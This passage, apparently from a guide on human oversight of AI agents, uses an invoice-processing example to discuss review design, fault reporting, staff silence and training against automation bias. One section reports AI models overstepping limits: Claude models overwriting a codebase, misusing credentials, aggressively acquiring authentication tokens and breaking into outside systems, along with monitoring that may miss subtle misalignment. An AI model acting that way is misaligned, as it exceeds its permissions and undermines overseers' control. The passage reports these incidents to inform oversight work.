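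Better evidence supports making people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI system. Some saw its recommendation immediately, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the recommendation or ask for it. This second group followed wrong recommendations less often, but they least liked the designs that helped most. The experiment was controlled, but it tested only single pieces of advice. *Looks Fine to Me* and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues both mention the method as a possible remedy, but neither tested it on an agent's work.

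The improvement between the two rounds of programming tasks suggests that feedback on missed faults could help. The invoice company could show Joan every wrong payment discovered after she approved it, next to what she saw at the time. But if her supervisor uses these cases to rank her, she will mainly learn to dread them.

Software should take over any comparison it can make reliably, as the rules for duplicates and short deliveries already do. The test with dangerous commands supports this, at least for obvious dangers.

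A check of one invoice could combine these methods:

1. The screen shows the invoice and the delivery record side by side, but not the agent's conclusion.
2. The clerk types in the quantity that arrived and the quantity billed, in the same unit.
3. Software compares her figures with each other and with the agent's, and highlights any difference.
4. The screen lists recent bills from the same supplier, and she marks any that cover the same goods.
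5. She signs the payment or returns it. Returning it takes no more clicks than signing.

Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers in a log without noticing them. That matters less here, because the software will highlight the difference between "90" and "100" even if Joan copies them without paying attention. She still needs to read the right figures and recognise when two differently worded bills are for the same goods.

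Nobody has tested this procedure on invoices, so the company should try it on old ones first, in sessions of about half an hour with other work in between. The clerks will probably find the typing tedious and ask for a button that fills in the agent's figures, which would defeat the purpose. The company would also have to time the check again, because if the new steps stretched it from six minutes to eight, the two reviewers could read 45 invoices a day instead of 60.

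## Getting staff to report the faults they notice

Peter, the invoice company's resentful clerk, recognised seven faulty invoices but sent back only three. A better review screen would not have stopped the other four payments. A clerk who likes the company may show the same motivational disengagement, signing a doubtful payment because she sent one back last week and nobody replied.

### What engagement means

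The modern idea of engagement at work comes largely from the psychologist William Kahn. In *Psychological Conditions of Personal Engagement and Disengagement at Work* (1990), he studied counsellors at a summer camp and members of an architecture firm. He defined engagement as putting yourself into a role physically, cognitively and emotionally, and disengagement as withdrawing from the role and defending yourself.

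Kahn thought that people tacitly ask three questions in each situation: how meaningful it is to put themselves into the task, how safe it is, and how available they are to do it. When Peter finds a short delivery at four in the afternoon, he could sign the invoice simply because he doubts that returning it will achieve anything, because he expects his supervisor to complain again, or because he lacks the energy for the form. Kahn also observed that people withdraw faster from conflict with superiors than from conflict with peers.

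His study described these conditions without testing them. May, Gilson and Harter (2004) later found that all three were related to engagement at a US insurance company, meaningfulness most strongly. This is a difficulty for employers of overseers, because checking invoices that are nearly all correct is not very meaningful work.

### Engaged teams have fewer defects, but why?

Gallup defines engagement more loosely, as people's involvement in and enthusiasm for their work and workplace, and measures it with 12 questions. Its 2024 meta-analysis covered 183,806 business and work units in 347 organisations. The most engaged quarter of units had 32% fewer quality defects, 63% fewer safety accidents and 78% lower absenteeism than the least engaged quarter.

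These differences are large, but even an enormous sample can't show whether engagement or better results came first. Engaged staff may work more carefully. People may also enjoy their jobs more when the machines work and nobody gets hurt, or a good manager may improve both morale and safety. Harter and colleagues (2010) followed 2,178 business units over time and found stronger evidence that staff attitudes affected results than the reverse. However, they measured outcomes such as customer loyalty, staff retention and profit, and several of the researchers worked for Gallup, which sells engagement surveys and advice. Comparing the top quarter with the bottom also exaggerates how much most teams could improve.

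The figure is also hard to apply to AI agents because Gallup's defects are mostly faults in a team's own work, whereas staff overseeing an agent have to catch the agent's faults. The invoice agent gets 2% of invoices wrong regardless of how the clerks feel about their jobs. No published study appears to have measured directly whether engaged staff catch more of an agent's faults, so there is no basis for claiming in a business case that a more engaged accounts department would reduce wrong payments by 32%.

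### Why staff keep quiet

Morrison and Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that withholding concerns is often a collective habit, and that managers' beliefs and the organisation's structure make it the default. If everyone in accounts believes that the finance director hates bad news, a new clerk will learn to keep quiet without ever meeting him.

NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* reports that 85% of the working business students interviewed had felt unable to raise a concern at work. Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* gives the same percentage for a 2003 study of 40 full-time employees by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin. The two figures may well come from the same interviews, and 40 people are too few for a reliable percentage. The interviewees' reasons for staying silent are more useful, and most of them apply readily to reporting an AI agent's faults.

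A clerk probably fears blame most when she has already approved the agent's mistake. If Joan discovers on Thursday that she approved a duplicate payment on Monday, reporting the agent's error means reporting her own. The supplier might return the money without anyone asking questions, so she has a reason to wait.

Other people stay silent because they expect a report to change nothing. NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015) lists this as the third most common reason in the 40 interviews. Experience often justifies the expectation. A clerk who has reported the same misread form three times without result has little reason to report it again.

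The most common reason interviewees gave for not speaking up was fear of getting a bad label and damaging their relationships. With AI, the label might be "resistant to change", and it could harm an employee's career. Writer (2026), a company that sells AI agents, surveyed 1,200 executives with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. It found that 77% said employees who refuse to become proficient in AI won't be considered for promotion or leadership roles, and 60% planned to lay off people who can't or won't use it. Reporting a fault requires using the tool closely, so it is quite different from refusing to use it, but a clerk who has read those figures may not trust her managers to see the difference. Junior staff seem to feel the most pressure to use AI. In SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey by an association for human resources professionals, 45% of entry-level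 and early-career workers felt pressure to use it in their roles.

Staff who fear for their jobs may report too few faults or too many. A clerk may keep quiet because each fault she reports could help the company improve the agent until it needs fewer clerks. Or she may report every trivial slip to prove that the agent can't replace her. A credible promise to protect jobs weakens both motives.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) surveyed 381 South Korean employees in three rounds and found that those whose organisations used more AI felt less safe speaking openly at work. SHRM found higher engagement where employers took an open approach to introducing AI. Both results are correlations, and neither study measured how many AI errors people noticed but did not report.

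### The hospital units with more reported errors

The best-known evidence on reporting comes from an observational study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996). Edmondson compared eight units in two US teaching hospitals and expected the better-led ones to make fewer drug errors. Medical investigators counted the errors over six months, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential reports from staff. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, but they were higher in units where staff thought well of their nurse manager. The correlation between error rates and ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly.

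Edmondson proposed that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. Two findings support this. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, but errors that the chart review also found correlated at only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, visited the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely followed the error rates, apart from one unit.

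Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the stricter wards tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse there who had made a mistake compared herself to a naughty two-year-old. Managers in the more open wards often wore scrubs and talked about their own errors. Edmondson later popularized the term "psychological safety" for this sense that a team is a safe place to admit mistakes, ask questions or disagree.

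The study covered eight units, and only 55% of the staff who received the survey returned it. Edmondson acknowledged that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors that were discovered. The survey score for willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rate, but this was not statistically significant with so few units. Still, the contrast between voluntary reports and chart reviews is hard to explain if the better-led units were simply careless.

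The differences were between wards of the same hospital, so they depended heavily on the immediate manager. If the invoice company's chief executive praises openness in a video and Peter's supervisor complains about the backlog the same afternoon, Peter will believe his supervisor. The supervisor could do more to encourage reporting by telling the team about a duplicate invoice she once approved.

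The study also affects how managers should interpret their own fault figures. Suppose the clerks report two of the agent's faults in April and 15 in June, after the company simplifies the form. The agent may have got worse, but it is at least as likely that the clerks are reporting faults they used to let through. If the finance director responds by demanding fewer faults, the clerks will probably just report fewer of them.

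### What surveys of "sabotage" count

Some executives suspect that staff are sabotaging AI, not just staying silent about its faults. The AI company Writer announced in April 2026 that 29% of employees, and 44% of Gen Z employees, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The full headline of *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) described these workers as "intentionally sabotaging" the roll-out.

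Writer's examples of sabotage are entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI, though most people would take the word to mean breaking something on purpose. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds opting out of AI training and ignoring company guidelines. A salesperson who pastes a customer's email into an unapproved chatbot creates a security risk, but she isn't resisting AI and may be keener on it than her colleagues are.

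The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools. Writer's announcement gives this as its first example of sabotage, yet only 29% of employees count as saboteurs, so that figure must leave out some who did it. The survey also included only employees who already used generative AI at work, so nobody in it had rejected the technology altogether.

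In the previous year's survey, 31% of 800 employees said they were sabotaging their company's AI strategy, according to Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* (2025). The most common acts were entering company information into an unapproved tool (27%) and using tools the employer did not permit (20%). About one in ten reported tampering with performance figures, deliberately producing poor work, or refusing AI tools or training, so even this smaller group includes acts that differ widely in seriousness.

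Employees' motives for sabotage also vary. Angelo reports that 30% of the self-described saboteurs in 2026, or about 9% of all employees surveyed, feared that AI would take their job. Another 28% were concerned about security, and 26% blamed a poorly executed strategy. An employee who refuses to put customer records into a leaky tool is doing what an overseer should do, but she should also report the problem.

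In the 2025 survey, 16% of employees said they had known of an AI security leak and not reported it, which Writer counted as a form of retaliation. The figure is hard to judge without knowing how many employees had noticed a leak. It would mean that four-fifths of them kept quiet if 20% had noticed one, but only a fifth if 80% had. Some may also have kept quiet because they feared blame or expected no reply, rather than to retaliate.

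Writer sells a platform that puts a company's AI tools under central control, so it benefits when executives worry about unapproved tools. Its surveys are reasonable evidence that many staff break the rules on AI, but poor evidence that a third of the workforce is trying to make AI fail. A manager who believes that claim may start treating fault reports as attacks.

### From fault to correction

A wrong payment is corrected only if a clerk sees the invoice, notices the fault and reports it, and someone acts on the report. Suppose the two reviewers read 60 of the 400 invoices at random, so they see 15% of the faulty ones. They notice 60% of the faults they see and report 50% of those they notice, and the company acts on 80% of the reports in time. All four rates are invented, though Peter's reporting rate, three out of seven, is a little below the assumed 50%.

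Multiplying the rates gives 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.036, so the company corrects 3.6% of the agent's faults. At eight faults a day, the agent makes 80 in ten working days, and the company corrects about three of them.

| Change | Share of faults corrected | Faults corrected per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Act on every report | 4.5% | 0.36 |
| Notice 90% of the faults seen | 5.4% | 0.43 |
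| Report 90% of the faults noticed | 6.5% | 0.52 |
| See 75% of the faults | 18% | 1.44 |
| See 75% and report 90% | 32% | 2.59 |

The company should start by increasing the share of faults that clerks see. If they see only 15%, they can correct no more than 1.2 faults a day, even if they notice and report every one they see. The mix of automated checks, risk-based selection and random sampling described earlier was assumed to show them six of the eight daily faults (75%) without any extra reading.

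Reporting also becomes more valuable once selection improves. Raising the reporting rate from 50% to 90% corrects an extra 0.23 faults a day under random sampling, but an extra 1.15 with the mixture. If a wrong payment costs £300 on average, those extra corrections are worth £69 and about £346 a day, respectively. The company should therefore improve selection first, but it needn't wait to remove the form that Peter has to fill in, since removing it costs almost nothing.

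The calculation treats the four rates as independent, which they probably aren't. If reporting becomes very easy, clerks may return more invoices that are correct, and the finance manager may take longer to reach the real faults. The calculation also undervalues some reports because it counts one invoice at a time. If the agent misreads one supplier's form twice a week, a single report that leads to new instructions could prevent about 100 wrong payments a year.

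### What pilots report, and to whom

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident and told their company. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, NASA removes the names, and analysts look for hazards. NASA alerts the people who can fix the hazards and publishes extracts from the reports in a monthly newsletter. The FAA generally waives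 the penalty for an accidental violation if the person files a report within ten days, but not for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

People in aviation have filed more than two million reports, so a scheme like this can overcome a good deal of fear. The number of accidents it has prevented is much harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because filing is voluntary.

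The invoice company can copy the separation between the person who receives a report and the person who could punish its author, but confidentiality is harder to copy. With two reviewers, everyone in the department would know who wrote a report about invoice 212, even without a name on it. The company therefore has to rely on its promise not to blame people for much of the protection that pilots get from anonymity. Clerks also have no licence to protect, so they need another reason to report, such as seeing that the last report led to something.

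The Dulles crash is also a reason to share reports outside the company. Another customer may run the same version of the agent, so the company should report every confirmed fault to the vendor and ask what other customers have found.

### A reporting procedure for the invoice agent

The company already has a "Pause" button and a rule for objections. A procedure for faults could add the following:

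- There is one channel. Clerks use a "Report" button on the review screen, and warehouse and helpline staff, who have no login, use one email address or telephone number. Every report goes onto the same list, which both the finance manager and an internal auditor read.
- Nobody faces discipline, a worse appraisal or a lower bonus for an honest report, even about a payment they signed themselves. The promise does not cover fraud or knowingly signing a wrong payment after the procedure starts.
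- The "Pause" button also works for a single supplier, so that a clerk needn't freeze the whole queue.
- The finance manager confirms each report by the end of the next working day. Within five working days she tells the person who sent it what the company will do, or why it will do nothing.
- Once a month, everyone who works with the agent receives a list of the reports and their outcomes, without names.

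The auditor is included because the finance manager probably chose the agent and may not want to hear that it miscounts boxes. The starting date in the second rule would let Peter report the four payments he signed last month without being punished. The company would then have a chance of recovering the money, which is worth more to it than punishing him.

Managers may worry that clerks will stop the agent too often. Toyota faced a similar problem with the cord that lets assembly workers signal a fault. Pulling it calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. There is more time to check a payment. If the company sends its payments to the bank at five o'clock, a clerk who stops one supplier's payments at eleven in the morning delays nothing, provided someone looks at them by the afternoon. If a clerk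 keeps stopping the agent for no good reason, the company should talk with them about what counts as a fault before it considers taking the button away.

The monthly list might look like this:

| Report | What we found | What we did |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads "10 units" as ten items when this supplier means ten boxes. | Correct. It had misread 14 invoices since May. | We changed its instructions and are recovering two overpayments. Clerks will read all of this supplier's invoices until August. |
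| A supplier told the helpline that we had paid too little. | The agent was right. The warehouse record was wrong. | We corrected the record and paid the difference. |
| The agent should stop handling foreign invoices. | It got two out of 300 wrong, both by small amounts. | No change for now. We will check again after the next update. |

The last row matters as much as the first, because a clerk who hears nothing will assume that nobody looked. A clerk who hears back and disagrees can bring a third wrong invoice. The list should not show how many reports each person made, because clerks who are proud of a high count will report trivia and those embarrassed by one will stop reporting.

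No one has tested this procedure on an AI agent. It draws on aviation, Edmondson's research on hospital wards and the reasons people give for not speaking up, so the company should check whether reports increase and replies arrive on time. The first problem will probably be a missed reply deadline, in the week when the finance manager is closing the annual accounts.

### Staff reports inside an AI company

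Companies that build AI agents also rely on their staff to notice misbehaviour. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists informal monitoring during ordinary internal use among its safeguards, alongside automated monitoring. It says Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely took somewhat security-sensitive actions, such as trying to overwrite the main copy of a codebase or using login credentials in ways the user had not intended. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a separate Anthropic report that mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during an internal pilot.

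According to the February report, Anthropic staff weigh several factors when deciding how thoroughly to investigate a reported problem. They are more likely to set up a well-staffed effort for a major problem, and less likely to investigate a failure that is rare and has no clear path to catastrophe. Anthropic did not evaluate how well these investigations catch a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. It expects them to catch blatant cases but says they may miss subtle ones. As for the steps in the invoice example, the company describes how it acts on reports but gives no rate for noticing, reporting or acting. Anthropic's priorities are sensible for a developer worried about catastrophe, but a deployer would need different ones, because its clerks should report even a small billing error if it happens every week.

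Some of Anthropic's other arrangements let staff question the company's account. Anthropic gave its technical employees access to the passages it had removed from the public version of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, and said that internal reviewers would be asked whether the removals were appropriate. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to let the independent evaluator METR speak to its employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

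A 2025 California law on the most advanced AI models goes further. It requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, with monthly updates on the investigation. But the law protects people who warn about the company's conduct, and would not cover a clerk who reports a misread delivery note.

The same security incidents show why a record of warnings is useful. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, listed questions that it said the company had failed to answer fully, including whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned that such an incident could happen. The invoice company could expect the same question from its auditors after a £30,000 duplicate, and a dated list of reports and replies would let it answer.

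## Training staff to work beside and oversee agents

The monthly list of confirmed faults is also good training material. A clerk who has seen the agent read ten boxes as ten items has learned something about that agent that a general course on AI couldn't teach her. Employers often start with a general course because it is easy to buy, but these courses mostly cover how to use the software, which is probably the easiest part to learn.

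### Three kinds of training

Training can teach people to use an agent, to recognise its failures, or to keep doing the work without it. A clerk using the invoice agent has to know what it can access and what the "Pause" and "Report" buttons do. To recognise its failures, she has to know where it tends to go wrong and which document would show the mistake. She also needs to be able to match an invoice to an order herself, partly in case the agent breaks down, but mainly so that she can tell when it has matched one wrongly.

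Being good at one of these doesn't make someone good at the others. In the experiment with coding agents described earlier, advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

| Who | Using the agent | Recognising its failures | Doing the work without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Instructions, permissions and logs | Enough to judge a fault report | Enough to know how long a proper check takes |
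| Clerks who review | The review screen and its buttons | Every known kind of fault, with practice | Regular practice on real invoices |
| Warehouse staff | Which parts of the delivery record the agent reads | Questions about deliveries that make no sense | No extra training |
| Helpline staff | Where to see why a payment is late | Complaints that suggest a wrong payment | How to trace a payment by hand |
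| Department heads | Nothing | Costs charged to the wrong budget | No extra training |

The last three groups only supply the agent's information or receive its output, so half an hour of training may be enough for them. Employers can easily forget these staff, who sometimes notice a fault first. For example, a helpline worker may hear from an underpaid supplier weeks before the accounts show a problem.

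### Warnings and experience

A course that mainly warns staff that AI makes mistakes will add little, because few people still need to hear it. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US and found high awareness of such mistakes. Many respondents also said they checked the output.

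Letting people experience failures during training seems to work better. The best evidence comes from experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology with an older kind of automation. Participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the cause and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and flow rates.

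*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an earlier experiment of this kind with 24 participants. During training, some saw the diagnostic aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly.

The follow-up tested missed alarms. The participants, all engineering students, were told that the aid could fail and that they should check the system. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed two faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

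*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports a later, larger experiment with 88 students. All of them received the warning, and half also received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the test session. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before another wrong one.

| Failure in the test | Participants | Mistake among those only warned | Mistake among those who had also met a failure |
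|---|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 23 | 80% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked it |
| Second missed alarm | 23 | 22% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis, after missed alarms in training | 23 | About 74% in both groups followed it | About 74% in both groups followed it |
| Wrong diagnosis, after an earlier wrong diagnosis | 88 | 20% followed it | 5% followed it |

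The warned group did as well as the trained group at the second missed alarm, presumably because they had learned from the first what the others had learned in training. A clerk will also learn from her first real duplicate, but that duplicate could cost £30,000.

The benefit did not carry over from one kind of failure to another. Students who had experienced missed alarms were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. The invoice company should therefore have its clerks practise catching each kind of fault separately. A clerk who has learned to question the agent's matches may still fail to notice that it never opened the delivery record for a payment.

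Experience didn't protect everyone either. In the larger experiment, 11 people followed the wrong diagnosis. Five of them had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five seemed hardly aware of what they had looked at. Teaching Joan to open the delivery record won't help if she doesn't take in what it says, so the practice should make her type in the quantities, as the proposed check does.

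These experiments used small groups of students and test sessions of two hours at most, so they can't show whether the effect lasts for months. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey also worked on the Berlin experiments. The two conclusions are compatible if training makes the errors rarer without eliminating them.

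Warnings do have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI system that was always wrong about one type of pattern. In the first phase, warned participants misclassified 32% of these patterns and unwarned participants 35%, while warned participants who worked without AI misclassified 4%. In the second phase, the three groups' error rates were 15%, 24% and 6%, respectively. The warning made little difference at first, but it seems to have limited how much of the AI's bias people adopted.

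### Trials with newer AI

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on decisions made with AI, found that attempts to improve how people rely on AI, including training, have had mixed results.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases they appeared in, scores on those cases fell by about twice as much. According to NEJM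 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The course may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison, but the doctors were still far from immune. A course of the same length, 20 hours, would cost £2,400 in staff time for six clerks who each cost £20 an hour.

More specific knowledge may help more. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) studied people searching for defects in video games. When the AI misjudged a defect, testers were right 32.2% of the time without its help and 20.3% with it. Testers who had both the AI's help and background knowledge for the task were right 27.4% of the time, recovering about 60% of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

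Staff need precise knowledge of where an agent fails. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) taught people descriptions of where a language model tends to fail, then asked them to predict its failures on exam questions. Their predictions improved in ten subjects, nine of which the descriptions named, and got worse in four. In those four, people seem to have applied a description to questions it didn't fit. Telling a clerk that the agent "struggles with building firms" could mislead her in the same way. It would be better to tell her that the agent misreads quantities when a particular supplier writes "units".

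Training can also make staff distrust agents. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* cites an earlier finding that people trusted an AI system less after seeing it make a mistake, even though it clearly outperformed humans. A clerk who leaves training determined to find the agent's mistakes may send back dozens of correct invoices.

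*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how to display AI advice, shows that people can distrust the advice without being much good at spotting its errors. The advice was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. About two thirds of these overrides rejected correct advice. Random overrides would have rejected correct advice three quarters of the time, so participants did only slightly better than chance.

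An overall score can improve even when people catch fewer errors. In the same experiment, participants using the most detailed display correctly decided whether to follow the advice 66.9% of the time, up from 61.8% with the simplest one. But they overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%. The overall score rose because they accepted more of the correct advice. A training provider could report the same kind of improvement, so the invoice company should count missed faults and wrongly returned invoices separately.

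### Skill loss among endoscopists

The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others.

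The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. That is a drop of six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients,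 a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, which also suggests that something else may have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted patients with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

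| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

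The evidence of skill loss is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study.

The invoice clerks' situation resembles the Polish one more closely, because the agent will remain in use. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still performed nearly half of their examinations without it. If their skill really declined, working without AI that often was not enough to prevent it, and one day a month without the agent would give the clerks far less practice. They should therefore get feedback on that day's work.

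The agent also takes over more of the job than the colonoscopy system did. A doctor with AI still steers the camera and looks at the screen, but the agent does the whole match. A laboratory study, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), found that people had problems returning to manual work after using the most automated of the aids it compared. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over, so they need more skill than usual.

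### Rotation, breaks and separate roles

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities needed to oversee it. The Norwegian result gives reason to doubt that this always happens, but many of the measures the paper proposes cost little and would be sensible even if skills did not fade.

Mitchell and colleagues collected the measures from earlier research but did not test them. They recommend using several together. In the table, "agents" means AI agents as defined earlier, which excludes chatbots and diagnostic aids.

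| Measure | For the invoice team | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Each clerk processes some invoices from start to finish | Not tested on agents. The colonoscopy studies are the nearest evidence, and they conflict |
| Practice in judging AI output | Clerks look for known faults in old invoices | Carried over from older automation. With coding agents, people did better after feedback, but there was no comparison group |
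| Learning to recognise fatigue | Clerks learn the signs that they have stopped reading | Not tested on agents. Carried over from general research on how people monitor their own thinking |
| Breaks and shifts | Half an hour of review, then other work | Not tested on agents. Carried over from research on fatigue and vigilance |
| Rotation | Clerks alternate between reviewing, supplier queries and manual invoices | Not tested on agents. One source is a 1996 study of people monitoring automated systems |
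| Reviewers who gain nothing by approving | No bonus or target depends on how many payments a reviewer signs | Not tested on agents. Carried over from work on the conditions for effective oversight |

Joan might notice that she can't remember the last supplier's name, or that she is looking for the signature box before the quantities. Those are useful signs of fatigue, but tired people are poor at judging how tired they are. Mitchell and colleagues note that breaks and rotation work even when the overseer's judgement has declined. The company should therefore schedule fixed breaks and treat lessons on fatigue as an extra.

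In a team of six, a clerk who reviews only one week in six may forget what she learned about the agent, and a clerk who reviews every day gets no relief. The company could rotate reviewers within the day, with four clerks sharing the six hours of review in half-hour sessions. Each would then review for 90 minutes, instead of two clerks reviewing for three hours each.

Separating reviewers from people who gain by approval is harder. Peter gains from signing because his supervisor complains about the backlog, and the supervisor gains because her own manager measures it. Neither gets money from the agent's success, but both have a reason to let a doubtful payment through. The company could stop setting queue-size targets for reviewers and their managers. The internal auditor, who already reads the fault reports, could settle disputes over whether a returned invoice was faulty.

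### A programme for the invoice team

The company could start by giving the clerks a two-hour introduction and the finance manager and her deputy six hours of training on instructions, permissions and logs. The programme would then have three main parts.

Before a clerk reviews live payments, she practises on 40 old invoices in eight half-hour sessions. Ten contain faults the agent made, including duplicates, short deliveries, misread units and delivery records it never opened. She learns the answer after each invoice. She should know that live invoices contain far fewer faults, so that she doesn't return everything that looks odd. The trainers record the faults she misses and the correct invoices she returns, but nobody uses the results in her appraisal. Planting errors in the live queue would instead measure how well the checks work.

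Each clerk spends one day a month working without the agent. The clerks take different days so that the agent can carry on with the other invoices. For seven hours, the clerk processes new invoices from start to finish, which comes to 42 at ten minutes each. The agent processes the same invoices separately but cannot queue payments for them. In the last hour, the clerk compares her results with the agent's and looks into every difference. If the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, the six clerks would find about five of its errors a month, along with some of their own.

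When the vendor replaces the model, the clerks test the new version on old invoices, and then everyone spends an hour practising what has changed. The trainers also drop lessons that no longer apply. If the agent is about to get a new permission, such as holding back part of a payment without approval, the clerks practise before the company switches that permission on. Anyone who misses the session does not review payments from the new version until she has caught up.

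The costs below assume £20 an hour for staff, £40 for the finance manager and her deputy, and four changes a year. They exclude any vendor fees.

| Part of the programme | Hours in the first year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction for six clerks, two hours each | 12 | £240 |
| Instructions, permissions and logs for two managers, six hours each | 12 | £480 |
| Practice on past faults for six clerks, four hours each | 24 | £480 |
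| Monthly day without the agent for six clerks | 576 | £11,520 |
| One-hour session for six clerks after each change | 24 | £480 |
| Two half-hour briefings for 12 warehouse and helpline staff | 12 | £240 |
| Preparation by two clerks who act as trainers | 72 | £1,440 |
| Total | 732 | £14,880 |

The monthly day accounts for more than three quarters of the cost. Without it, the programme costs £3,360. Suppose the reviewers see six faulty invoices a day, or 1,500 a year. Suppose also, as before, that clerks report half of the faults they notice, the company acts on 80% of those reports in time and a wrong payment costs £300. Each extra percentage point of faults noticed would then prevent six wrong payments a year, worth £1,800. To pay for itself, the cheaper programme would need to raise the share of faults noticed by about two points, and the full programme by about eight.

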